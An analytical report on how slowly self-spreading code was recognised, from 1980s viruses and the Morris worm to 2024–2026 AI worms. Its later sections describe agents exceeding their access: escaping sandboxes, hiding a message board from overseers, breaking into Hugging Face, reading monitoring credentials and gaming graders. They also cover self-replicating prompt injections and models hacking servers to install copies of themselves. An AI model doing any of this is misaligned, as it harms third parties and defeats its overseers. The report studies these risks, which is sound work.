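The Bureau of Standards and the Pentagon's computer security center had relevant duties, and the center's chief scientist had discussed viruses with Dembart. But neither agency was responsible for helping a university or a company during an outbreak.

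If recognition means committing money, staff or rules, then explaining the delay by saying that nobody had staff for this is partly circular. The explanation is still worth keeping, because officials agreed to create CERT within two weeks of the Morris worm and needed no new science to do it.

### Theories of ignored warnings

The sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into British accidents over an 11-year period. He found that disasters go through an incubation period, in which warning signs build up unnoticed until some event makes them impossible to ignore. *Disaster Incubation*, an essay on the idea, traces the term to his 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*.

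*Barry Turner*, a review of Turner's work, includes his 1976 summary of the features common to such cases. Institutions hold rigid beliefs, a different problem distracts them, they neglect complaints from outsiders, and they play down the danger as it emerges. Much of this fits the years before the Morris worm. Spies distracted the military from other kinds of attack, several people had complained to Berkeley about sendmail, and an IBM spokeswoman called the Christmas Tree program an inconvenience.

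Turner's account fits a little too easily, because he worked backwards from disasters, and organizations where nothing goes wrong also have rigid beliefs and neglected complaints. The start of an incubation period is also as debatable as the start of the recognition delay.

*The Dynamics of Crisis Lifecycle for Emergency Management* (Laugé, Sarriegi and Torres) groups Turner with Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist who also found that crises often incubate for a long time. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan described how engineers got used to damaged seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Each time a shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, until a seal failed in January 1986 and destroyed Challenger. She called this gradual acceptance the normalization of deviance.

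Vaughan's idea that people get used to breaking a standard when nothing terrible happens fits the sendmail debugging option well, since it stayed on for years after people reported it. Her idea fits the earlier history badly, because there was no standard for self-copying programs that people could get used to breaking. The Xerox researchers also did the opposite of what she described by adding safeguards after their accident.

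The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covers hazards such as asbestos. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999. Four years is quick by comparison. The agency recommends monitoring for early signs of harm and paying for research into blind spots. Cohen requested this kind of monitoring when he asked to put traces on shared computers.

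### Could anyone have known that Cohen was right?

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House security official, and R. P. Eddy try to identify Cassandras, experts whose sound warnings people ignore, before events prove them right. They use 24 criteria, according to an IBM article about the book. Clarke told Big Think that the criteria fall under four headings: the person warning, the decision maker, the issue and the critics.

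Cohen was a credible person to give the warning. He had degrees in electrical engineering and information science, and measurements from five trials. MIT News reported Clarke's view that sound warners ask other experts to prove them wrong, and Cohen offered to let the staff watch everything he did. But he was a student with no institution behind him, which weakened his position.

Cohen's warning was hard to accept because few people in 1984 knew of any virus outside a laboratory. Clarke describes a "first occurrence syndrome", in which people dismiss a danger because it has never happened before. Whether decision makers have a response available also matters, and Cohen's own mathematics may have made it seem that they had none. In 1989 Application Configured Computers ruled out preventing viruses because Cohen had "proved conclusively" that it was impossible. He had proved only that no detector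 could be perfect, but a busy manager could easily remember the proof and forget the cheap precautions he had suggested.

One security officer among the decision makers would not read Cohen's proposals. Cohen's prominent critics did not dispute his results. Jerry Lobel of Honeywell objected to discussing viruses in public, and William Murray thought few people would want to write them.

Cohen therefore passes most of the test, but we already know that he was right. In a *Book review* (2018), the blogger Bayesian Investor complains that only small parts of *Warnings* explain how to recognize valuable warnings and ignore the rest. To illustrate why this matters with invented numbers, suppose five warnings in every 100 are sound, and a checklist accepts 80 percent of the sound ones and 20 percent of the others. It accepts four sound warnings and 19 unsound ones, so anybody who acts on all 23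 is wrong more than four times out of five.

### The Michelangelo scare of 1992

Michelangelo was a virus that infected the start-up area of floppy and hard disks. If somebody started an infected PC on 6 March of any year, the virus overwrote parts of the hard disk with random data. It was named after the artist because one of the first people to analyze it noticed that 6 March was his birthday; the code contained no reference to him. Graham Cluley's *Memories of the Michelangelo virus* credits its discovery to Roger Riordan of Australia in February 1991, while White, Kephart and Chess place it in New Zealand.

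The Michelangelo virus scare began with real infections. *Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992) reconstructs it day by day from news agency reports. On 28 January 1992, the agencies reported that the computer maker Leading Edge had shipped up to 500 infected computers. Another company had sent out about 900 infected disks, and on 2 March Intel stopped shipping a network program after finding the virus in 839 packages.

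The estimates grew much faster than the evidence. On 11 February Reuters reported that the virus was on five million computers. The figure came from John McAfee, by then the head of a leading antivirus company. Two weeks earlier he had said that about 6,000 sites had reported the virus the previous year. If no other sites had been infected, five million would mean an average of more than 800 infected machines at each. McAfee told Smith, in *The Little Virus That Didn't*, that he had extrapolated from a study of 600 sites and had always given a range: "50,000 to 5 million, take your pick".

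| Date in 1992 | Who gave the figure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | United Press International | Hundreds of thousands of computers could lose data |
| 11 February | McAfee, through Reuters | 5 million infected |
| 2 March | McAfee, on television | More than 1 million infected |
| 3 March | Klaus Brunnstein, Hamburg University | 15 percent of PCs in Germany and 25 percent in the United States infected |
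| Before 6 March | Charles Rutstein, a security researcher | No more than 10,000 infected |
| 6 March | AT&T | 2 of about 250,000 PCs lost data |
| After 6 March | Associated Press and *USA Today* | A few thousand affected worldwide |
| After 6 March | McAfee | About 10,000 struck |

Even the low estimates made after the event are unreliable. McAfee counted the calls he received from victims and guessed that they made up 5 percent of the total, which implies about 500 calls. The reporters' figure of a few thousand included 2,400 machines at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, but only 400 machines there had any virus, and few of those had Michelangelo.

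McAfee said that the damage was low partly because so many people had taken precautions. This is a serious argument, because a warning that works always looks unnecessary afterwards. People had rushed to check their machines, and in some places they queued around the block for antivirus software. But these checks also showed how common the virus was. White, Kephart and Chess recorded unprecedented numbers of virus reports in the two weeks before 6 March, and the Stoned virus was found about three times as often as Michelangelo. If Michelangelo had been on millions of machines, people would have found far more of it. IBM's researchers had estimated that ordinary hardware failures would ruin about as many hard disks on 6 March as the virus would.

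The scare led people to remove viruses they might not otherwise have found for a long time. It also cost businesses a great deal of money and spread bad advice. A newspaper columnist and a television science editor told people to leave their computers running from 5 to 7 March, advice that would have failed in a power cut. Some reporters were more careful. John Burgess of the *Washington Post* questioned the figures on 17 February, and Smith praised the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* for their restraint. Smith worried that embarrassed journalists would ignore the next destructive virus. Rosenberger found no virus stories from the news agencies on Friday 13 March, when the Jerusalem virus was due to activate again.

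### How hindsight distorts the story

In 1992 McAfee would have passed much of Clarke and Eddy's test, because he was an expert, had data, and was clearly alarmed. He did worse on letting others check his claims. He declined to give a *USA Today* reporter a working sample of the virus and was reluctant to name the companies it had hit. Refusing to hand out a live virus was sensible, and Rutstein refused too, but the reporter had nothing to check. Cohen, by contrast, had offered to work under supervision. McAfee also sold antivirus software, although he said the scare was bad for his business in the short term.

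Few histories are written about failed predictions, so people remember warners like Cohen better than the many who were wrong. In an experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, and those people judged that ending more likely than people who had not been told. Anyone who reads Cohen's paper after learning about the Morris worm is subject to the same bias. In LSE's *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010), Michael Power, a professor of accounting, warns that people tend to assign blame in retrospect when a warning seems to have gone unheeded.

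A manager who read Butler Cox in 1986 could have worried about fraud, hacking, jamming, wiretaps and the faint radio signals that computers accidentally give off. Nothing in that list suggested that viruses would soon be on the cover of *Time*. The European Environment Agency tried to address this difficulty in a second volume in 2013. Its contributors examined 88 supposed false alarms and concluded that only four were really false alarms. That is encouraging for people who issue warnings, but the contributors looked mostly at health and environmental rules, and the agency favors precaution.

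It is fairer to judge each refused request by the time and money it would have taken, whether or not the warning later came true. Nobody could reasonably have demanded a national response team in 1984. But studying old logs, giving administrators a second account and turning off sendmail's debugging option would have taken little of either, and each would have been worth doing even if an outbreak was unlikely.

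### The two periods compared

The best explanation for the slow recognition between 1949 and 1983 is that self-copying programs could reach few machines and most had harmless purposes. Neither reflects badly on anyone. The military's focus on secrets mattered less, because the Air Force still paid for research into deliberate attacks until it canceled the work in 1976. Karger and Schell's 1974 report was the main exception to the general lack of concern, and the attack it described could not spread from user to user.

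Those two explanations fail for 1984 to 1988, when millions of people had PCs and Cohen had described self-copying programs as weapons. The evidence for these years favors two others, that incentives were poor and that it was nobody's job to act. Both explain why even small requests were refused, and the second also explains why CERT was created so soon after the worm. Secrecy made the delay somewhat worse by keeping the NSA's alarm and practical advice from the universities where many of the early outbreaks happened. Part of the delay also came from reasonable doubt, since the outbreaks before November 1988 were small and many of the reports were wrong.

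## Has self-propagation been recognized faster in AI systems?

By most measures, institutions recognized AI worms faster than older worms. In 2025 the UK government was already testing whether AI models could copy themselves. About a year later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed a model breaking into a machine and installing a working copy of itself on it. With ordinary self-propagating code, the working demonstration came 17 years before the response.

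Recognition has been slower for text that spreads by getting AI agents to repeat it. Such text needs only another agent that will read it, whereas an agent that copies itself to another computer needs one powerful enough to run its model. Researchers demonstrated this kind of text in March 2024, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's early safety rules dealt with self-copying agents.

### How text spreads between AI agents

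A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and an email it has just opened all as text, and nothing reliably marks the email as something to read but not obey. Prompt injection exploits this. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who plants a prompt on a website, where an AI model finds it while helping a user with a task.

Fred Cohen listed three conditions that let a virus spread. One is that the computer can treat any information as a program. AI agents meet that condition unusually well, because any sentence they read might work as an instruction.

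The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, according to *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next*. Willison uses it for attacks on applications built on language models. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described an indirect form, in which the attacker hides instructions in a page or document that the model will read later.

A prompt injection can propagate itself if it gets the agent to copy it into its output, such as a reply or a shared file. The agent then treats the text both as instructions to follow and as data to copy, as von Neumann's self-copying machine does with its description. The Christmas Tree program of 1987 spread only when people typed its name, but an injection may spread without any human action if the agent answers mail on its own.

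Whether the text dies out depends partly on how many agents it can reach. Suppose an infected assistant sends m messages before somebody notices, a fraction a of the recipients have agents that read their mail, and a fraction c of those agents copy the text. On average, each infected assistant then infects R others:

R = m × a × c

As an invented example, suppose the assistant sends 50 messages, 10 percent of recipients have such agents, and one in ten of those agents copies the text. R is then 0.5, and the outbreak fades. If 40 percent of recipients have such agents, R is 2, and new infections double at each step even though the text is the same. The spread of agents into ordinary offices therefore increases the danger by itself, as the growth of the Internet did in the 1980s.

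### Morris II and OpenAI's simulations

In March 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated self-propagating text and named it Morris II after the 1988 Morris worm. It spread between AI email assistants that look up earlier messages when they write new ones. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records Morris II as an exercise and lists prompt self-replication as a separate technique.

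That October, *Prompt Infection* (2024) described similar attacks on groups of agents that work together. In social simulations, the infection followed a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then flattens as uninfected agents run out. Kephart and White's equation for computer viruses gives the same curve. The more capable GPT-4o was not inherently safer than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

OpenAI found self-propagation in its own models in June 2026. It uses an automated attacker named GPT-Red, which sends a model a prompt, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI says it used an unprecedented amount of computing power to train GPT-Red. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), an article in a Chinese trade publication, quotes OpenAI's description of the experiment, in which the attacker had to get a model to carry out a harmful task and repeat the attack where others could read it.

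It succeeded with email, files, code comments and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. In one simulation, the agent also deleted a folder of reports. The vulnerable models were research versions based on GPT-5.4-mini and, in the Slack test, GPT-5.5.

OpenAI published the results on 25 September under the title "Self-replicating prompt injections exist" and said it had seen no effects outside simulated tools. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, points out that each example shows one agent copying the text, but none shows a second agent picking it up and copying it again.

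Morris II had done the same thing more than two years earlier, so it is hard to accept OpenAI's stated reason for publishing, that this type of attack was new. OpenAI did add evidence that an automated attacker could find such text for recent models. It also responded by making self-replication one of the goals it gives GPT-Red in training, so future models will be exposed to such attacks before release. OpenAI expects this to make them more resistant. CBINEWS suggests that the training could backfire by making models stealthier, but offers no evidence.

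More resistant models would lower c in the equation above, possibly enough to bring R below one, so the defense does not have to be perfect to stop an outbreak. This matters because prompt injection may never disappear completely. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged this.

### Agents that copy themselves to other computers

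A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. An agent that copies its weights to another machine, along with the software that lets it act, could therefore keep running there without its developer.

In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute divided self-propagation into parts and tested them separately. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, covered four areas: obtaining resources, getting model weights out, installing a copy on other computers, and keeping it running there long-term. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

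This is less alarming than it sounds, because a model gets ten attempts and passes if at least one succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 7 percent of attempts passes slightly more than half the time, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.52. The tests are also separate, so they don't show whether a model could do all the parts in a row.

Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process and reported in 2025 that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70 percent of attempts, according to Air and colleagues. But the researchers had given it direct access to the target computer, so it did not have to break in.

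Palisade Research, the safety group behind the May 2026 study, did make its agents break into servers. Air and colleagues prompted each agent to take over a web server and install a working model there. Each server had one flaw that was fairly easy to exploit and no further defenses. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, have weights that anyone can download.

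| Model | What it copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% (9 of 124) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 13% (4 of 31) | 13% (4 of 31) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% (16 of 59) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | A Qwen model | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% (2 of 36) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | A Qwen model | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% (29 of 40) |
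| GPT-5 (August 2025) | A Qwen model | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% (0 of 50) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | A Qwen model | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% (12 of 82) |

The highest figure, 81 percent, is the rate at which a model installed a Qwen model rather than a copy of itself, because Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights. Refusals also lowered some success rates substantially. GPT-5.4's fell from 33 to 15 percent because it refused more than half the time. Refusals offer less protection with Qwen, because anyone who has its weights can train the model not to refuse.

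Copies could make further copies, but less reliably. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19 percent of runs against the first server. Its copy succeeded in 9 percent against the second, and the next copy in 6 percent against the third, again excluding refusals. At these rates, the chance of completing all three steps with one attempt at each is about 1 in 1,000. Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain of three in 2 hours and 41 minutes, from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Nobody intervened after the first prompt. This single success doesn't establish how often such chains would be completed.

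At a success rate of 6 percent, a copy would need about 17 attempts, on average, to produce one more. It would have to find suitable machines to attack, but in Palisade's tests the researchers told the agent where its target was. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with powerful graphics processors.

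In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues got around part of this obstacle with a worm that carried a freely available model able to run on a single graphics processor. Infected machines that were too weak to run the model sent their queries to infected machines that could. The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, all with common security weaknesses. After seven days, it had spread to an average of 20.4 machines (61.8 percent), and in the most extensive case it had produced seven generations of copies.

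On average, the worm gained a high level of control over 23.1 of the network's 33 machines, or 70 percent. Guan and colleagues describe this as 73.8 percent of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the worm correctly identified.

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching those flaws stops it, but this one worked out an attack for each machine. It also used published security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. Many administrators failed to patch their machines in the weeks before Code Red, and a worm that can turn an advisory into an attack within days would leave them less time to patch.

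David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who did not take part in the study, calls it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. Patching one vulnerability would not stop this worm, but it used known vulnerabilities, and each patch would leave it fewer ways in. The quotation in Page's (2026) headline, *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, therefore overstates the problem.

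Palisade released its prompts and test setup, while Guan and colleagues withheld important details, informed the Canadian government and planned to give access only to vetted researchers. Lobel and Cohen had disagreed over the same choice in 1984.

Anthropic studied self-replication on much cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reported on 12 October that small models may be months away from being able to spread across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. In their tests, a small model set up and ran an AI model on eight of nine types of hardware, which suggests that an AI worm could work out how to use unfamiliar devices on its own. According to Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices*, Anthropic also spread one model across 15 television boxes with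 four gigabytes of memory each.

The evidence for the rest of the forecast is thinner. Small models could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Only larger models, starting with GLM-5.2, completed the whole process, and only in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman predicted that if small models kept improving at their historical rate, they would reach the same level by the end of 2026, and worms would be possible "soon after".

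They expect such a worm to double over days, whereas Code Red doubled in minutes and Slammer in seconds. Defenders would have more time to react, but a worm on household devices would have no central point to switch off.

### Is the alarm overdone?

In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security, said the test environments in Palisade's study were "like soft jelly in many cases". He thought the results might look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Jeffrey Ladish, who co-wrote the study, said in the same article that we are "rapidly approaching the point" where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

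O'Reilly has the stronger argument about the test conditions. Air and colleagues acknowledge that their servers lacked firewalls and intrusion detection, and that the servers stored login details where real applications rarely do. The largest Qwen model also takes up about 119 gigabytes. Many offices would notice a transfer that large leaving their network, though a company that moves AI models every day might not. But easy tests can still show a trend. On the same kind of server, the success rate rose from 6 percent with Claude Opus 4 to 81 percent with Opus 4.6, released nine months later.

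In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, other critics accept the technical results but worry more about criminals using AI agents than about AI getting out of control on its own. The evidence mostly supports them. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by the end of 2025, although success on its replication tests had risen from 5 to 60 percent in two years.

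Models have tried to copy themselves in tests that researchers designed to encourage it. In a 2025 study that Air and colleagues cite, more than half the models tested did so when they were under pressure to keep a service running and had the means to copy themselves. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three instances of the same Claude model, given conflicting instructions for rewriting a shared program, deployed self-replicating malware against one another. Anthropic had designed the test to resemble behavior it had already seen in real use, so the result is harder to dismiss as artificial.

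Motive matters less for worms than for other fears about AI. The Morris worm had no goals of its own, and one student was enough to release it.

### Has an AI worm spread in the wild?

Nobody appears to have confirmed an AI worm in the wild by early December 2026. Morris II was a demonstration, OpenAI's examples were simulations, and the self-copying agents ran on machines researchers had set aside for them. OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July during security tests, but OpenAI describes this as models escaping a test and gaining access to outside systems, which is different from a worm.

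*OpenAI自曝：AI模型或已在全网秘密植入自我复制提示词*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, repeats a rumor that AI models may have secretly planted self-replicating prompts across the web. It cites OpenAI's September report and a television remark by the politician Andrew Yang, who was passing on the view of an unnamed laboratory head. OpenAI's report cannot confirm the rumor because it covers only simulations.

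The lack of confirmed cases is only moderately reassuring. Companies whose computers were infected by viruses in the 1980s often kept quiet about it, and people who notice a self-propagating email written in plain English might not recognize it as an attack.

The first AI worm in the wild might also be much smaller than the ones Palisade tested. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that agents such as the open-source OpenClaw consist largely of text files of about 50 kilobytes. The files for the largest Qwen model in the Palisade study are more than two million times as large. An agent that copied only its text files could restart on any computer with access to a suitable model, but a commercial provider could cut off copies that used its model.

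### Rules that came before the demonstrations

AI companies made rules about self-copying agents before anyone had shown that an agent could break into a machine and install itself. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities, including autonomous replication. OpenAI also tracked this ability in its Preparedness Framework. If rules count as recognition, these companies recognized the threat while it was still mostly hypothetical.

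Both companies then loosened their rules, as Air and colleagues recount. In 2024 Anthropic made replication a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require the stricter safeguards, and in 2026 version 3.0 of its policy removed replication from the thresholds for those safeguards. In 2025 the second version of OpenAI's framework moved replication from the abilities it tracked to a research category, so it no longer held up a model's release. Both rules had already changed when Palisade demonstrated the ability in May 2026. Either company may have changed its policy again since.

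A reasonable argument for the change is that an agent that can copy itself is much less dangerous if it cannot break into other people's computers, and a rule about hacking ability would cover many of the same models. Both companies also kept working on self-replication. OpenAI added it to its training against attacks, and Anthropic's researchers published the October warning. But unlike research alone, a rule that can delay a release gives a company a reason to act even when acting is expensive.

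The original rules would also have missed the models that copied themselves in the Palisade tests. These were Qwen models, which anyone can download and which Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies do not cover.

### How the delays compare

The same six stages used for viruses and worms give different orders for the two kinds of AI worm.

| Stage | Text that spreads between agents | Agents that install themselves elsewhere |
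|---|---|---|
| Described | By March 2024 | By September 2023 |
| Demonstrated | March 2024 (Morris II) | 2025 with access provided; May 2026 with a break-in |
| Seen to cause harm | Simulated damage only | No damage outside test machines |
| Warned about as a threat | By March 2024 | By September 2023 |
| Found in the wild | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Acted on by an institution | June 2026 (OpenAI) | September 2023 (Anthropic) |

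About 2 years and 4 months passed between the demonstration of Morris II and OpenAI's work on self-replicating injections, compared with about 17 years between Creeper and CERT. The delay for AI may have been even shorter, because OpenAI was already training its models to resist prompt injection in general, and another company may have acted sooner without announcing it. For agents that install themselves, Anthropic's first rule came about 2 years and 8 months before Palisade's demonstration, and well before the 2025 Fudan tests.

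Part of this improvement came from experience with earlier worms. Creeper's developers had no harmful worms to learn from, whereas the researchers who built Morris II named it after one. Outside researchers were also studying the danger before an outbreak. The research organization GovAI published a peer-reviewed report on it, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026).

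The AI figures also look better because the two kinds of response differ. CERT was a standing public team that any site on the Internet could call, whereas Anthropic's rule was a promise about its own models, which it could and did rewrite. The UK AI Security Institute, a public body with staff assigned to the problem, is a closer match to CERT. If we date recognition from its 2025 tests instead of Anthropic's policy, recognition came only about a year before Palisade's demonstration and at roughly the same time as the Fudan results.

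## How quickly were the AI agent incidents of 2026 recognized?

Even without an AI worm in the wild, AI agents broke into another company's servers in 2026 and filled a stranger's website with messages to one another. In the best-documented case, people at OpenAI saw agents getting around their restrictions in late May, but the company stopped them only after an alarm nearly eight weeks later. By then the agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Hugging Face had announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.

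### Reward hacking

The break-in began as reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. If the grader checks only the answer, a copied answer scores as well as one the model worked out. Impossible tasks make this worse because honest work on them always scores zero, so even a shortcut that succeeds once in a hundred tries scores higher on average.

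OpenAI had studied the problem a decade earlier. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an agent from that time that played a boat-racing game and collected the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. In a more recent example, from the training behind the Hugging Face break-in, an agent had to re-create a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and got a high score, which reinforced the behavior.

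The delay is about ten years if counted from the boat race, but that figure has the same weakness as the 39 years counted from von Neumann's lectures. Both counts start from something harmless, in this case a boat going in circles. Developers took reward hacking seriously well before 2026, and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has seen. OpenAI was much less prepared for agents that would attack another company to cheat on a test.

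### The escapes disclosed in April and May

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* that two developers had already disclosed escapes from test environments. In April, Anthropic said it had told an early version of its Mythos model to try to break out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The model succeeded and emailed a researcher about it. In May, OpenAI said an internal model had got around its restrictions to post benchmark results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its instructions were to post them in an internal Slack channel.

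The OpenAI case was the more worrying of the two because nobody had asked that model to escape. The blogger thezvi, writing about what seems to be the same case, noted that models mostly escaped to report that they had finished their work. A developer who relies on such reports won't learn of an agent that escapes for another reason.

There was also a warning about GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that later attacked Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the model tried to cheat so often that METR could not confidently measure its abilities.

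### What OpenAI's staff saw before July

The fullest account of the early signals is in OpenAI's 26 August technical report. OpenAI meant the agents in these training runs and tests to work separately, and many of them to have no internet access. They could install software from an internal store called Artifactory. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Others found notes there and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found ways to reach the internet through the store.

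Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents going online when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI has not said which team it was or what the team did next.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

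A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the store. Responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it, took it offline and fixed the flaw they knew about. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the end of the next day the agents were back on the internet with a new board.

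This was largely a failure to pass on information. Edward Wang's message about the Morris worm also went unread when it was needed, but his colleague was busy with an emergency. OpenAI, by contrast, had more than a month to connect the sightings.

OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying blog post, published the same day, says they "should have". The blog post's wording is an admission of fault, and it fits the evidence better, because staff had seen the forbidden behavior twice and had not stopped it.

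### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the safety group Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

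Impossible tasks seem to have been the main trigger. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

Many agents had already found the answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, because they expected it to check how they had found those answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

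Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not yet know that its models were responsible.

The alarm that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests came at 12:03 Universal Time on 19 July, when its monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's own network. Responders began shutting down the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, and the two concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

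OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. The activity that set off the alarm was separate from the attack, so OpenAI might have taken longer to find out if the agents had left its own network alone. It probably would have found out eventually, because Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

The evidence about the agents' behavior is stronger than the evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI agents. OpenAI could redact their findings, but METR says the text notes every redaction that was important to the conclusions. Their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation, so the dates of the missed signals come from OpenAI alone, though it had little reason to invent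 facts that made it look bad.

### The German wiki

In another incident, agents left thousands of messages on DseWiki, a mostly inactive German-language wiki for programmers. They seem to have been sharing answers because their tasks had a time limit. OpenAI had allowed these agents to use the web. The researchers who spoke to Fortune (2026) believe these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

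Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives the main dates. The agents began posting on DseWiki on 24 May. On 2 June, a moderator noticed the posts and removed them as spam. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits, and some agents backed up pages because the moderator was deleting them. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down, but the training run may have ended.

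The moderator was the first person known to have noticed the spam, but had no obvious way to tell that it came from an AI company's experiment. Outside researchers worked that out in late August, according to TechSpot. The Hugging Face attack had prompted Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen to search the open web for traces of AI agents. They published their findings on 4 September.

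Reuters, quoted by Willison, reported that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people told Reuters that attempts to investigate more widely had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident, but that denial leaves open whether anyone else did. Willison thought a cover-up would make no sense because the evidence was on public websites.

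According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI gave a different reason for its silence, saying the behavior was "similar to the ones we'd shared". This reason has some merit, because OpenAI had already published research on misbehaving agents, and posting on a wiki is much less serious than breaking into a company. But somebody outside OpenAI had to clean up the wiki, and the moderator could not have learned where the messages came from by reading a general account of how models misbehave.

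Volunteers soon found other apparent cases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds were small, many had no independent confirmation, and volunteers had not traced the activity on most of the new sites to any company. When Axios published its article, OpenAI had acknowledged only the activity on the German wiki.

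### OpenAI's reporting framework and other disclosures

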